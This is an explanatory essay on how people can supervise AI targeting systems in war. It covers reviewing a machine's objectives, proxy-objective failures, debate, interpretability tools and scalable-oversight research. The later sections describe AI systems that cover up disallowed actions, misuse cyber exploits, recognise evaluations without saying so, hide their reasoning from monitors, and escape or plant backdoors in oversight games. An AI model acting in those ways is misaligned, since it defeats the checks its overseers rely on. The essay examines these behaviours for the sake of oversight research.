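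In its commentary on the 1977 protocol, the Red Cross committee says that the test leaves commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement" and should rest on common sense and good faith. The legal scholars Markus Gunneflo and Gregor Noll argue that militaries have instead come to treat targeting as an optimisation problem that trades off civilian harm against military advantage.

American forces partly took this approach with the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval. It varied with the target and the surroundings, and was sometimes zero. Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, explains that the number determined who had to decide, not which strikes were lawful. Critics reply that people anchor on such figures, so a commander with a limit of ten may come to regard nine deaths as acceptable. The Pentagon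 had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018. Without the targeting records, it is hard to tell whether they made commanders less careful.

The criticism is convincing against a program that calculates whether harm is excessive, because no formula can settle how to weigh a child's life against a missile launcher. It is weaker when numbers are used for narrower purposes. An estimate of civilian deaths can alert an officer to a dangerous strike, and a cut-off of zero means that every strike that might kill a civilian is referred to someone more senior. The officer still has to consider what the estimate omits.

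Limits on use can sometimes remove the need to turn proportionality into a formula. If a weapon operates only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, there is no expected harm to weigh. Missile defence on the open sea can often meet that condition, but air strikes on a city can't, so a person still has to weigh the harm they are expected to cause.

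## Reviewing a machine's objectives case by case

Another remedy is to have people review the machine's objective before each mission. A person who has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage may be able to do it then instead of for each strike. Once people approve the objective, the machine applies it to whatever it finds. If a program makes 500 recommendations during a mission, an officer who spends a minute on each needs more than eight hours. Two officers could instead spend an hour each reviewing the objective, and this would take no longer if the program made 5,000 recommendations.

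### Prediction and judgement

The main argument for dividing the work this way comes from economics. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, distinguish prediction from judgement. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a lorry carries missiles. Judgement is deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. They expect human judgement to become more valuable as the price of machine prediction falls, just as demand for butter rises when bread gets cheaper. In a military operation, judgement means setting the objectives and the rules of engagement, which they regard as political and moral matters "where AI is of little help".

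Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, developed the underlying model and illustrated it with a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose, with invented figures, that refusing an honest customer costs the bank £5 and paying a thief costs £100. If p is the probability of fraud, the expected cost in pounds is 100 × p for approving the payment and 5 × (1 − p) for refusing it, so the bank should refuse when p is above about 4.8%. If refusing an honest customer costs £20, the threshold rises to 16.7%. The bank should therefore refuse a payment with a 10% chance of fraud in the first case and approve it in the second, although the prediction is the same.

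Working out a payoff takes thought, and in this model the decision-maker may need one for every combination of action and situation. The strike nomination, with 30 yes/no facts and two buttons, has more than two billion combinations. An objective replaces a table of all those payoffs with a formula that people can read in an hour. The formula also gives values to combinations nobody has thought about.

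Whether people can set payoffs in advance depends on the task. Goldfarb and Lindsay think machines can take over where goals are clear and data plentiful, as in logistics. Clear goals combined with poor data lead to targeting errors. In intelligence and planning, data are plentiful but the judgements are hard, so people have to guide and audit the machine. Case-by-case review suits this kind of work best, because a staff may be able to agree on priorities for one night's operation without agreeing on priorities for every war.

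Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines could handle the most frequent situations, where people already know the best action, and the rarest, where nobody can do better than a default. Human judgement would cover the situations in between. This division of work requires a safe default, which a crew under missile attack doesn't have.

Reviewing the objective does nothing about wrong predictions or bad data, such as the outdated entry for the school at Minab.

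### Two plans and a missing harm

Suppose a program compares two plans for attacking a missile force. Plan A should disable 10 targets and kill 4 civilians, and plan B should disable 7 targets and kill 1 civilian. The objective is the number of targets disabled minus w for each expected death:

| Weight on each death (w) | Plan A (10 − 4w) | Plan B (7 − w) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 6.5 | A |
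| 1 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | B |

Plan A wins if w is below 1 and plan B wins if it is above 1, because plan A disables three more targets and kills three more civilians. An officer can therefore restate the choice of weight as a question that a lawyer or another commander can debate: is disabling one more target worth one more civilian death? The staff can also set a limit of three expected deaths, which rules out plan A at any weight.

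Suppose that plan B would also wreck a pumping station and cut off a town's water. The objective has no term for water, so an officer could try every weight from 0 to 1,000 without learning about the pumping station. If the staff add a penalty of 4 for cutting off the water, plan B's score at w = 2 falls from 5 to 1, and plan A ranks first with 2. The review therefore has to look for terms missing from the objective as well as check the weights.

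### How far a proxy objective can go wrong

An objective that leaves out the water supply is a proxy objective, and in theory optimising one can do unlimited damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with several attributes that people value and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of each attribute is always better, but resources are limited, so the robot can't keep raising one without eventually lowering another. The robot keeps improving its objective for as long as it can.

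Their theorem holds if any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, which can result from diminishing returns. The robot will then eventually push true value below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens whichever optimisation method the robot uses and whichever attributes the objective includes, as long as it leaves out at least one.

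A headquarters with 100 staff hours to divide between finding targets and checking them shows the mechanism on a small scale. Let the true value of the work be the square root of the hours spent finding plus the square root of the hours spent checking, so that each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The machine's objective counts only the hours spent finding:

| Hours finding | Hours checking | Machine's objective | True value |
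|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 | 36 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 75 | 13.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

The objective improves in every row, but true value rises slightly and then falls. A short trial that stopped at the second row would make the objective look sound.

Two of the theorem's assumptions limit what it implies for a single mission. It assumes that the omitted attribute can fall very far, but here the loss stops at 10 because nobody can spend fewer than zero hours checking. It also assumes that optimisation continues indefinitely, but a drone with two missiles and an hour's fuel will stop long before it reaches the theoretical limit. The theorem is more worrying for a system that ranks targets throughout a campaign.

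### Updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can prevent the decline by changing the objective as the world changes. At each review, they should include the attributes where a little more of the limited resource would add the most value. When the headquarters spends 36 hours finding targets and 64 checking them, an extra hour of finding is worth about 0.083 and an extra hour of checking about 0.063, so an objective that counts only finding is briefly a good one. At 50 hours each, an extra hour of either is worth the same, and the staff should stop the machine from moving more hours.

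This guarantee holds only if the machine does not waste resources. A wasteful machine could drop 60 hours of checking to gain one hour of finding, which would improve its objective but cut true value from 14 to about 8. If the machine might do this, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. The world must also change slowly between reviews. If the machine moves 14 hours and then waits, the staff can stop it at the best point, but if it moves all 64 before anybody looks, true value has already fallen to 10. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, so a review every morning might easily have been too slow.

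The model also assumes that people know what they value and can tell which attributes matter most at each moment, including ones the objective omits. Reviewers who have forgotten about the water supply can't add it, however often they meet. So the proof supports frequent review by people who notice what is missing, but it doesn't show that real people would notice.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose making the machine leave every attribute outside its objective unchanged, so that gains on the objective are not offset by losses elsewhere. A program under that rule would reject plan B because it changes the water supply, even if nobody had thought to mention water. They concede that this is hard to build, because the list of things to leave alone is long and partly unknown. An air strike also changes many things at once, so a strict version of the rule would forbid nearly every strike.

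### Objectives have dimensions too

Replacing thousands of decisions with one objective helps only if people can understand the objective. The two-plan example has two attributes and needs one relative weight. An objective with 20 attributes needs 19. The staff can fix one weight at 1 and set the others relative to it, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change how the plans rank.

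A simple sum also ignores interactions between harms, which often matter. Losing the water supply, for example, is worse if the hospital has also lost its electricity. Twenty attributes form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so including every pairwise interaction raises the number of weights from 19 to 209. At five minutes each, a staff could discuss 19 weights in about an hour and a half, but 209 would take more than 17 hours.

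Working case by case reduces this burden. If tonight's plans differ only in targets, deaths, fuel and time, then only three relative weights and at most six interactions can affect the choice, whatever values the plans share on the other 16 attributes. The objective then has few enough effective dimensions to review in a meeting. However, the staff see only the plans that the machine shortlisted using the objective under review. A plan that spares the pumping station may have missed the shortlist because it used slightly more fuel.

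### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much information people and machines must exchange to agree. In this model, N participants each estimate the value of M objectives, starting from different beliefs and private information. They agree when their estimates for every objective differ by no more than ε with high probability. In the worst case, according to Nayebi, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

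M × N² × log(1/ε).

Faster computers can't lower this minimum, because it counts the information that has to pass between the participants.

The proof for one officer and one machine uses an objective whose value depends on the sum of two numbers, one known only to the officer and the other only to the machine. A message of t bits can distinguish at most 2^t cases, so a short message leaves too many possible values for the sender's number. For the officer's and machine's estimates to agree within 0.01 with 95% probability, the message needs at least log₂(0.95/0.02), or about 5.6 bits. Twenty such objectives need about 111 bits, about the size of 14 letters of text.

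The bound is therefore no obstacle to reviewing 20 objectives. It becomes severe only if the number of objectives is enormous, as it would be if every combination of circumstances had its own objective. The N² in the formula also looks too high. Nayebi adds up the bits that each pair of participants needs, but one officer could collect everyone's numbers and send back the total, which would serve all the pairs at once. The N² doesn't affect a review between one person and one machine.

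The later conference version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), contains a result that is more troubling for a military staff. When participants begin with different beliefs and revise them gradually, the minimum for a broad class of exchanges also grows in proportion to the number of possible situations, which is about a billion with 30 yes/no facts. This is still a worst case, and a mission that fixes most of the facts in advance would avoid much of this growth.

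Nayebi advises compressing or prioritising the objectives and concentrating oversight on the most dangerous situations. This conflicts with the theorem about omitted attributes. A staff that shortens its list from 20 attributes to five makes the review manageable, but the machine could then damage the other 15 because its objective omits them. A constraint such as "Do not cut off the water" eases the conflict somewhat because it keeps water in the objective without requiring anyone to decide how many missile launchers the water is worth.

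### From commander's intent to goals and constraints

Officers already state objectives in words. A commander's intent briefly describes an operation's purpose and what success would look like, so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan breaks down. Someone or something has to translate that description into numbers before a machine can use it.

Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2023), in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, tested such a translation with the board game Risk. Participants placed 14 troops on a map and rated six goals from −100 to 100, such as how much they wanted to fight battles. They chose up to eight constraints, such as having troops on a certain continent, and then described their strategy in ordinary language. The team collected 1,053 examples from 230 people and trained a small language model to recover the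 goals and constraints from the description and the troop positions. It then compared the model with human readers and with the version of ChatGPT available at the time, on 30 examples the model had not seen:

| | Goals right (of 6) | Constraints right (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| Human readers | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The model beat the human readers, which is evidence against the idea that only people can work out what a commander values. Agrawal and colleagues had assumed in 2019 that there was "no current way for an AI to impute a utility function". The model still got more than half of the goals wrong, though the scoring was strict. It had to place each goal in the correct one of five ranges, and a near miss may have counted as an error. Tambwekar and colleagues also point out that people use such scales differently, so a 60 from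 one player may mean the same as a 90 from another.

The human score is the more worrying result for a review because it suggests that people are poor at recovering the priorities behind a strategy from a description of it. The readers were paid participants recruited online who had just learned the task, and a staff officer who has worked with a commander for a year should do better. The test was easier than real work in one respect, because participants wrote their descriptions after filling in the goals and constraints, and their wording probably echoed the form. The team did not train an agent to play by the translated objectives, so it is unclear how much harm a wrong translation would do.

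Today's language models are far more capable than the ones in this test and would probably score higher. A staff should still have the commander check the numbers. The simplest way is to state their consequences in a sentence the commander can reject, such as "This objective allows one civilian death for each extra target."

### Plain-language orders in a simulation

In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023), from Airbus and the German armed forces, trained an agent to change its behaviour when a person changes its stated priority. In their simulation, the agent leads a battalion of up to ten companies against an opponent. It receives a map, tables of each side's forces and a priority in words. Each priority had its own reward, the number the agent learns to maximise, and the team mixed priorities at random during training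 so that a single agent learned to follow them all.

The same trained agent moved its companies differently when the priority was attacking as quickly as possible than when it was losing as few of its own troops as possible. Prioritizing low losses usually worked better. An agent trained with three priorities improved more slowly at first than one trained with a single priority, but later overtook it. A companion tool runs a scenario many times under different priorities and compares the results, so an operator can see before the mission starts how changing the objective affects the outcome.

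That is useful for a review because the officer doesn't have to deduce behaviour from weights. Möbius and colleagues believe the tool makes the agent much easier to understand, but they report no user tests. The vocabulary is small and fixed, and an engineer has to design a reward for each new priority. The officer reads "as few own losses as possible", while the agent learned from an engineer's formula for those words. Neither of the two priorities mentions civilians, and if the reward also leaves them out, a thousand simulated battles will provide no information about them.

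### Describing the decision-maker

DARPA took a different approach in its In the Moment programme, announced in 2022. The programme deals with decisions on which experts disagree, such as whom to treat first after an attack with many casualties. It describes each human decision-maker by a few attributes and tries to make an algorithm decide as a person with those attributes would. DARPA judges the programme by whether people are willing to delegate such decisions to the algorithm.

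For the programme, Brian Hu and colleagues built a set of 62 medical triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and a tendency to consider whether a patient deserves help. They found that plain-language instructions could steer language models towards different attributes without further training.

A commander can review six attributes in a few minutes and recognise a colleague in them. But such a short profile leaves out a lot, so two surgeons with the same fairness score may still disagree about a wounded prisoner. Willingness to delegate is also a weak measure of supervision, because people may willingly delegate to a machine that shares their blind spots. In the convoy example, an officer who never thinks about villages would have no objection to a program that ignores houses.

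In 2019, Pieter Elands, Leon Kester and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation that works for the armed forces, proposed that people write an explicit goal function, a formula that scores outcomes. People would keep this function separate from the software that searches for ways to score well, then compare the results with what they wanted and revise the function. The separation makes review possible, because staff can't examine an objective that exists only as patterns in a network's internal values.

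Kester and Nadisha-Marie Aliman also use Ashby's law to argue that a goal function needs enough variety to reflect the moral distinctions people make. This is in tension with Nayebi's advice to keep objectives few. TNO proposes to keep revising the function, which fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about updating but has the same weakness if the machine works faster than the people revising the function.

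### Continuous control instead of approval

Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, want to build the commander's intent into the software throughout an operation. They call this Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm, and present it as their own view, not the university's. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) set out the first version, which still required immediate human approval for choosing and attacking targets. Designers would write the basic logic, commanders would set the mission's parameters and ethical limits, and supervisors in the field could override the system. Annett and Giordano accepted the resulting delay because it also gave people time to assess proportionality.

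*Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, May 2026) moves away from relying on final approval. It argues that a person who approves only the strike comes in too late, after the software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Requiring approval at every earlier step would sacrifice the machine's speed. It instead proposes translating intent into constraints and weights that act on the machine continuously.

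They describe this in terms borrowed from signal processing. A(f) is the machine's activity at frequency f. Low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as policy, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function W(f) strengthens or weakens the activity at each frequency, much as an equaliser adjusts bass and treble. For example, a weight of 0.25 reduces the strength of a quick change of target from 0.8 to 0.2.

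The criticism of last-moment approval is sound. In the two-plan example, an officer who sees only plan A can't ask whether another plan would kill fewer people. The frequency model is less convincing, because how quickly something changes is a poor guide to how much it matters. The ban on attacking hospitals rarely changes, but the machine can break it in a single quick decision. Weakening all quick reactions would slow its response to a real missile. The article reports no tests of the model.

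SYNTHComm also makes the objective harder to review, because the weights change with the circumstances. If the weights depend on five yes/no conditions, such as whether the force is under fire, there are 32 sets of weights. With 20 attributes, the staff then have 608 numbers to examine, compared with 19 for a fixed objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof doesn't remove this difficulty, because in their model a person looks at the state of the world and chooses each new objective, whereas in SYNTHComm a rule written beforehand makes the change.

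Mission-by-mission review has the opposite problem, because the objective stays as the staff approved it while the situation changes. A weight on each death that suited an empty district at midnight may be wrong after 2,000 refugees arrive at 3 a.m. As a compromise, the staff can approve a range of weights. If the weight can vary between 2 and 5, the program can respond to events but will always rank plan B above plan A. If the range included 1, the program could reverse that ranking without further approval.

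### The steps of a review

In a sensible review, three or four people separately write down what the mission should achieve and what harm it could do before anyone opens the software, for the same reason that overseers should record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This fails if they all forget the same thing, which is likely when officers have similar training and read the same file. At least one of them should therefore know something the others don't, such as how the town gets its water.

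The staff then compare their lists with the machine's objective. Each item should appear as a goal or a constraint, or the staff should record why they left it out. Someone also has to read how each term is defined, because a familiar term may have an unfamiliar definition. "Expected civilian deaths", for example, may count people killed by the blast but not those who die in the following weeks because the pumps have stopped.

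Next, the staff vary the weights and note where the recommendation changes. If it changes at a weight of 1 and they had chosen 0.9, the choice is close and worth debating. An officer who already wants plan A can abuse this step by choosing a weight that makes it the recommendation. Setting the weights before seeing the plans would prevent that, but the staff would then have to weigh harms without knowing which ones the mission will cause.

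The staff then test the objective in simulated missions, including a few in which the right answer is obvious, such as rejecting a plan that would destroy a town's only source of water to hit one empty truck. If the simulation leaves out the water pipes, it can't reveal that the objective favors such a plan. A learned system may also have picked up a goal that differs from the written objective, and finding that out requires looking inside the model.

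If the staff approve the objective, they should also decide when the approval ends, such as after six hours or as soon as large numbers of civilians move into the area. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that when a machine solves one problem well, a clever adversary will change the problem, so these conditions should cover enemy behaviour too. The conditions only help if a sensor or person is watching for them. Reviewing forty missions a day at two person-hours each takes ten people working eight-hour shifts, and a smaller team will be tempted to reapprove yesterday's objective by changing only the date.

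After the mission, the staff compare the results with the lists they wrote at the start and correct the objective for the next mission. Disabled launchers show up on satellite images within hours, but illness from dirty water may take weeks to appear, in a town that none of the reviewers can visit. By then the machine may have carried out hundreds of missions with the same objective.

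## Using machines to help people supervise machines

Reviewers still have to notice what is missing from an objective or find the bad recommendations. Another machine could do some of that searching. If it can point to the one suspicious fact out of 30, the overseer has to understand that fact and can mostly ignore the other 29. The drawback is that the overseer then depends on two machines.

### Hidden aims or ordinary faults

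Cognitive neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) thinks overseers often don't know what goal a machine is pursuing. His MIT Technology Review article, *Why having "humans in the loop" in an AI war is an illusion*, describes an "intention gap" between what a system calculates and what a person can understand before approving a strike.

In a hypothetical case, a program instructed to delay enemy reinforcements recommends bombing a bridge. The officer sees a lawful target and a high chance of success, and approves. But the chance is high only because the program predicts that refugees will crowd onto the other road and block the enemy's lorries. The information on the screen is accurate, but the officer has unknowingly approved a plan that uses civilians as an obstacle. Maoz wants tools that would measure a program's intentions, drawing on research into how neural networks work internally and on the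 methods neuroscientists use to study intention in people.

The wartime record points to faults that engineers can measure. The large screens of the Vincennes' Aegis system did not show altitude, Patriot's software misclassified a jet, and the target list that included the Minab school relied on an out-of-date database. Nothing public suggests that any of these systems had a hidden aim. Engineers could divide targeting among small programs that each do one job, publish each program's error rate, and adopt a program only if it does better than the people it replaces.

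One such program could look only for target records that no longer match the site. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sites have changed, and the program flags 90 of them along with 5% of the 9,900 unchanged ones. It misses ten changed sites, but analysts have only 585 records to check, which takes about 293 hours at half an hour each, instead of 5,000 hours for the whole list. They don't need to know how the program compares images, because they can open the old and new pictures and see the wall for themselves.

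Kayser and Pletsch's point that users don't need to understand every internal detail of a weapon also favours measurement. The point is weaker for software that chooses targets, because the law requires an attacker to have reasons for the choice. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that commanders can hardly verify a target if they don't know what information the system used to choose it or how it weighed that information. Sullivan also finds that official interest in explanations is fading. NATO's first AI strategy made explainability a principle, but the revised strategy set no goals for it, and an American-led declaration in 2023 left it out.

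The officer needs evidence that someone can check, such as "a wanted man's phone connected here on four nights", rather than a list of a million network weights.

Maoz's argument does show a weakness in the case for measurement, because error rates come from tests and a language model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. A simple image classifier is unlikely to do this, but Maven has included the language model Claude. Hidden aims are also less hypothetical than they were. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. None of the incidents it describes involved a weapon.

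### Reading a model's internal activity

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and calculates each new list from earlier ones. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. With their simplest tools, they look for one pattern at a time. For example, they can record the activations for a prompt that describes a test, then subtract the activations for a nearly identical prompt that describes real use. In a toy network with two activations, the lists might be (3, 1) for the test and (1, 1) for real use. The difference is (2, 0), so the first number seems to represent whether the prompt describes a test. Subtracting (2, 0) from the activations while the network runs should make it behave more as it would outside a test.

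In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the work of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Neel Nanda says that a subtraction of this kind, using a single pair of prompts, produced a useful result on how models behave under evaluation. He harshly criticizes the field's older ambition to understand models almost completely, which contributed nothing to that result. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had already announced the team's change of direction.

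A search for one pattern finds only what somebody thought to look for. In the bridge example, an analyst would have had to suspect beforehand that refugees mattered. A method that translates activations into ordinary language could reveal things nobody asked about. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study:

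1. The first copy receives a list of activations and writes a description of it in words.
2. The second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original list.
3. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt list as close as possible to the original, so the description has to carry real information.

The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models the team studied. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being evaluated without saying so. The team supported these findings with independent methods. The team also had AI agents investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the translation tool did better than those using the comparison methods.

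The weak point is the reward, because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, nothing in the training explicitly favours descriptions that are faithful or easy to read. A description could include a false detail and still help the second copy rebuild the numbers. It could also omit a rare but decisive fact that hardly changes the numbers, an omission that other autoencoders tend to make.

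Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team on 3 December 2026, gives a similar assessment. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable and already supports monitors that Anthropic runs in production. However, the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Tools that help people supervise machines are becoming more necessary because an easier method is getting weaker. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this method promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has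 reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same trend in its own tests. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

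No published experiment has given military overseers any of these tools and counted the bad strikes they caught. A force that uses a contractor's model may not have access to its activations. The tools also address only some failures. A good translation might have mentioned the refugees in the bridge example, but for the Minab school it would probably have described a naval facility, because the database listed the school as one.

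### Debate before a human judge

Machines can also help by criticising answers. In the simplest version, a model lists the flaws in its own work or another model's, and a person decides which are real. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models defend opposite answers in front of a judge. Each model points out the other's errors, which is meant to help the judge recognise errors they could not have found alone. In a targeting debate, one model might argue that a building is a weapons store while the other points out a wall and a playground.

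Experimenters usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model defends an assigned answer, true or false, and the judge questions it. The judge's position resembles that of an officer who has one decision-support system and nobody to argue the other side.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both on disputed factual claims. Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy for every type of judge:

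| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 70.7% |
| AI model given a human persona, unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| AI model given a human persona, known to the debaters | 78.5% |

People were still wrong on about three claims in ten, which is better than the five in ten expected from guessing. The claims were controversial, and many strike nominations would be easier to judge. Others would be harder because the evidence is secret and the enemy may have planted some of it.

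A newer experiment gives a reason to keep human judges, although the table seems to favour replacing them with AI ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had one debater defend a true statement and the other a false one, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The experimenters assigned the sides because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. They also recorded what the judges believed beforehand, without telling the debaters. Human judges used the debate to correct their mistakes, while weaker AI judges did not. This is compatible with the results in the table, because a judge can score well by being right from the start and never changing its answer. But such a judge adds little as an overseer, whose purpose is to catch errors.

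Debate can also favour the wrong side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), which used 145 scenarios, found that models are more persuasive when they defend what they already believe. This helps the judge if the models' beliefs are correct. But if both debaters have learned from the same outdated database, which lists a school as a naval facility, the one defending that label has the advantage. People, including judges, also prefer evidence that supports what they already think, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats as a challenge for all methods of this kind. The Vincennes crew showed the same preference after someone had called the airliner a fighter.

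If two debaters each take three turns of 100 words, the debate is 600 words long and takes about two and a half minutes to read. A staff of 20 could read debates on 1,000 targets in about two hours, with each debate read by one person, but a Patriot crew with one minute could not finish one. Nobody has published a test of debate with military judges or real targeting files, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how many bad nominations such a staff would catch.

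### When the machine is much more capable

People would need help most with machines far more capable than themselves, and in that situation the help may also work less well. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between AI models. One model plays an overseer and the other tries to defeat the oversight. The team rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, where the chance that the overseer wins is

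1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400)),

and the gap is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. Equal players each win half the time, while an overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11, or 9%.

Each model had separate ratings for playing overseer and for playing opponent. The researchers then estimated how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, using its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, as an imperfect measure. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these success rates:

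| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap widens. Debate does best by far, but its 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better in debates, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

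No people took part in the games. Despite its name, Wargames is about an AI company rather than a military operation, and a third model determines what happens. Still, the differences between the games suggest that the nature of the task matters as well as the gap in ability, so armed forces may benefit from favoring tasks in which an error is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out.

### Who supervises the helper?

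A machine that helps the overseer can be wrong, so somebody has to supervise it too. If that takes another machine, the second machine also needs supervision, which is known as the regress problem.

One reply is to climb in small steps. People supervise a slightly more capable machine, and once they trust it, that machine supervises a slightly more capable one. Engels and colleagues point out that every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table applies their formula to a machine rated 400 points above the overseer. The last column assumes a task that favours oversight, so that an overseer would win 91% of the time against a machine of equal general ability:

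| Steps | Task that favours neither side | Task that favours the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

Each extra step makes oversight worse on the neutral task. One intermediate machine helps a little on the favourable task, but by the fourth step the accumulated risk has cancelled most of the gain. Adding intermediate machines therefore can't fix oversight that is weak to begin with.

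Filtering has a similar drawback. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that starts with probes that read activations, continues with an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and an automated investigation, and ends with a human response. Layers like these can greatly reduce how much people have to read. But if four layers each passed on 90% of the real problems they received, and each received only what the previous one had passed on, people would see about 66% of the real problems (0.9^4).

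Another reply is to combine many imperfect overseers instead of stacking them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method that compares each possible action with a safe baseline. Every overseer, which may be a person or a small model, scores both, and the penalty for the action is the sum of the differences:

penalty = |q₁(action) − q₁(baseline)| + |q₂(action) − q₂(baseline)| + …

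Here q₁ is the first overseer's score, q₂ is the second's, and so on. Take holding fire as the baseline, and let three checkers rate expected harm from 0 to 1:

| | Checker 1 | Checker 2 | Checker 3 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Strike A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Strike B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

A rule that stops any action with a penalty above 0.5 would allow strike A and stop strike B, even though only one checker flagged it. The proposal aims to give such rules formal safety guarantees. But the penalty is only as reliable as the checkers. If all three use the database that lists a school as a naval facility, the penalty for striking the school stays low.

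The most convincing reply is to ask the helper for evidence people can check. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out a plan by the research organisation Transluce for an AI "oversight assistant" that answers questions such as whether a model has an objective it would not disclose. The assistant would turn the question into a criterion people can test, then produce data that meet it. The overseer could then judge the data without trusting the assistant's opinion. Its developers would train the assistant on many oversight tasks with verified answers. This is still a plan, and it concerns AI models in general, not military ones.

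For targeting, a checkable answer might be a dated photograph with the playground circled. An officer can confirm that in a minute, however complicated the helper program that found it, so no further program is needed to check the helper. But if the helper raises no alarm, the officer has nothing to check and can't tell whether the building is safe to strike or the helper has missed something.

The remaining option is to plant known errors and count how many the helper misses. Like random checks of any machine, this doesn't require testers to understand how the helper works, but the result covers only the types of error they think to plant.

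### An independent view of the evidence

Effective automated help can make people worse at supervising. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when a rare failure requires them to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little direction. Users face a stream of approval requests and gradually stop reading them. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to write confident summaries that people can skim.

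Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop is a real safeguard only "if the human can independently see into the loop". They don't think better explanations alone will give people that view, because explanations can be wrong and can anchor the reader's judgement. The apartment-price experiments support this concern, and the finding that explanations made Israeli personnel less averse to a machine's advice doesn't refute it.

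Mitchell and colleagues recommend several practical measures. Two are familiar: overseers record their own view before seeing the AI's, and known errors are planted in the work they review. Auditors would also compare the agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions, and managers would watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Overseers would regularly do the underlying job without AI, and nobody would review work they stand to gain from. Research on other kinds of automation supports many of these measures, but the paper argues for them without testing them. Much of its evidence about AI comes from programmers and writers, and it reports no test with soldiers. It also warns that tracking overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on whatever is tracked.

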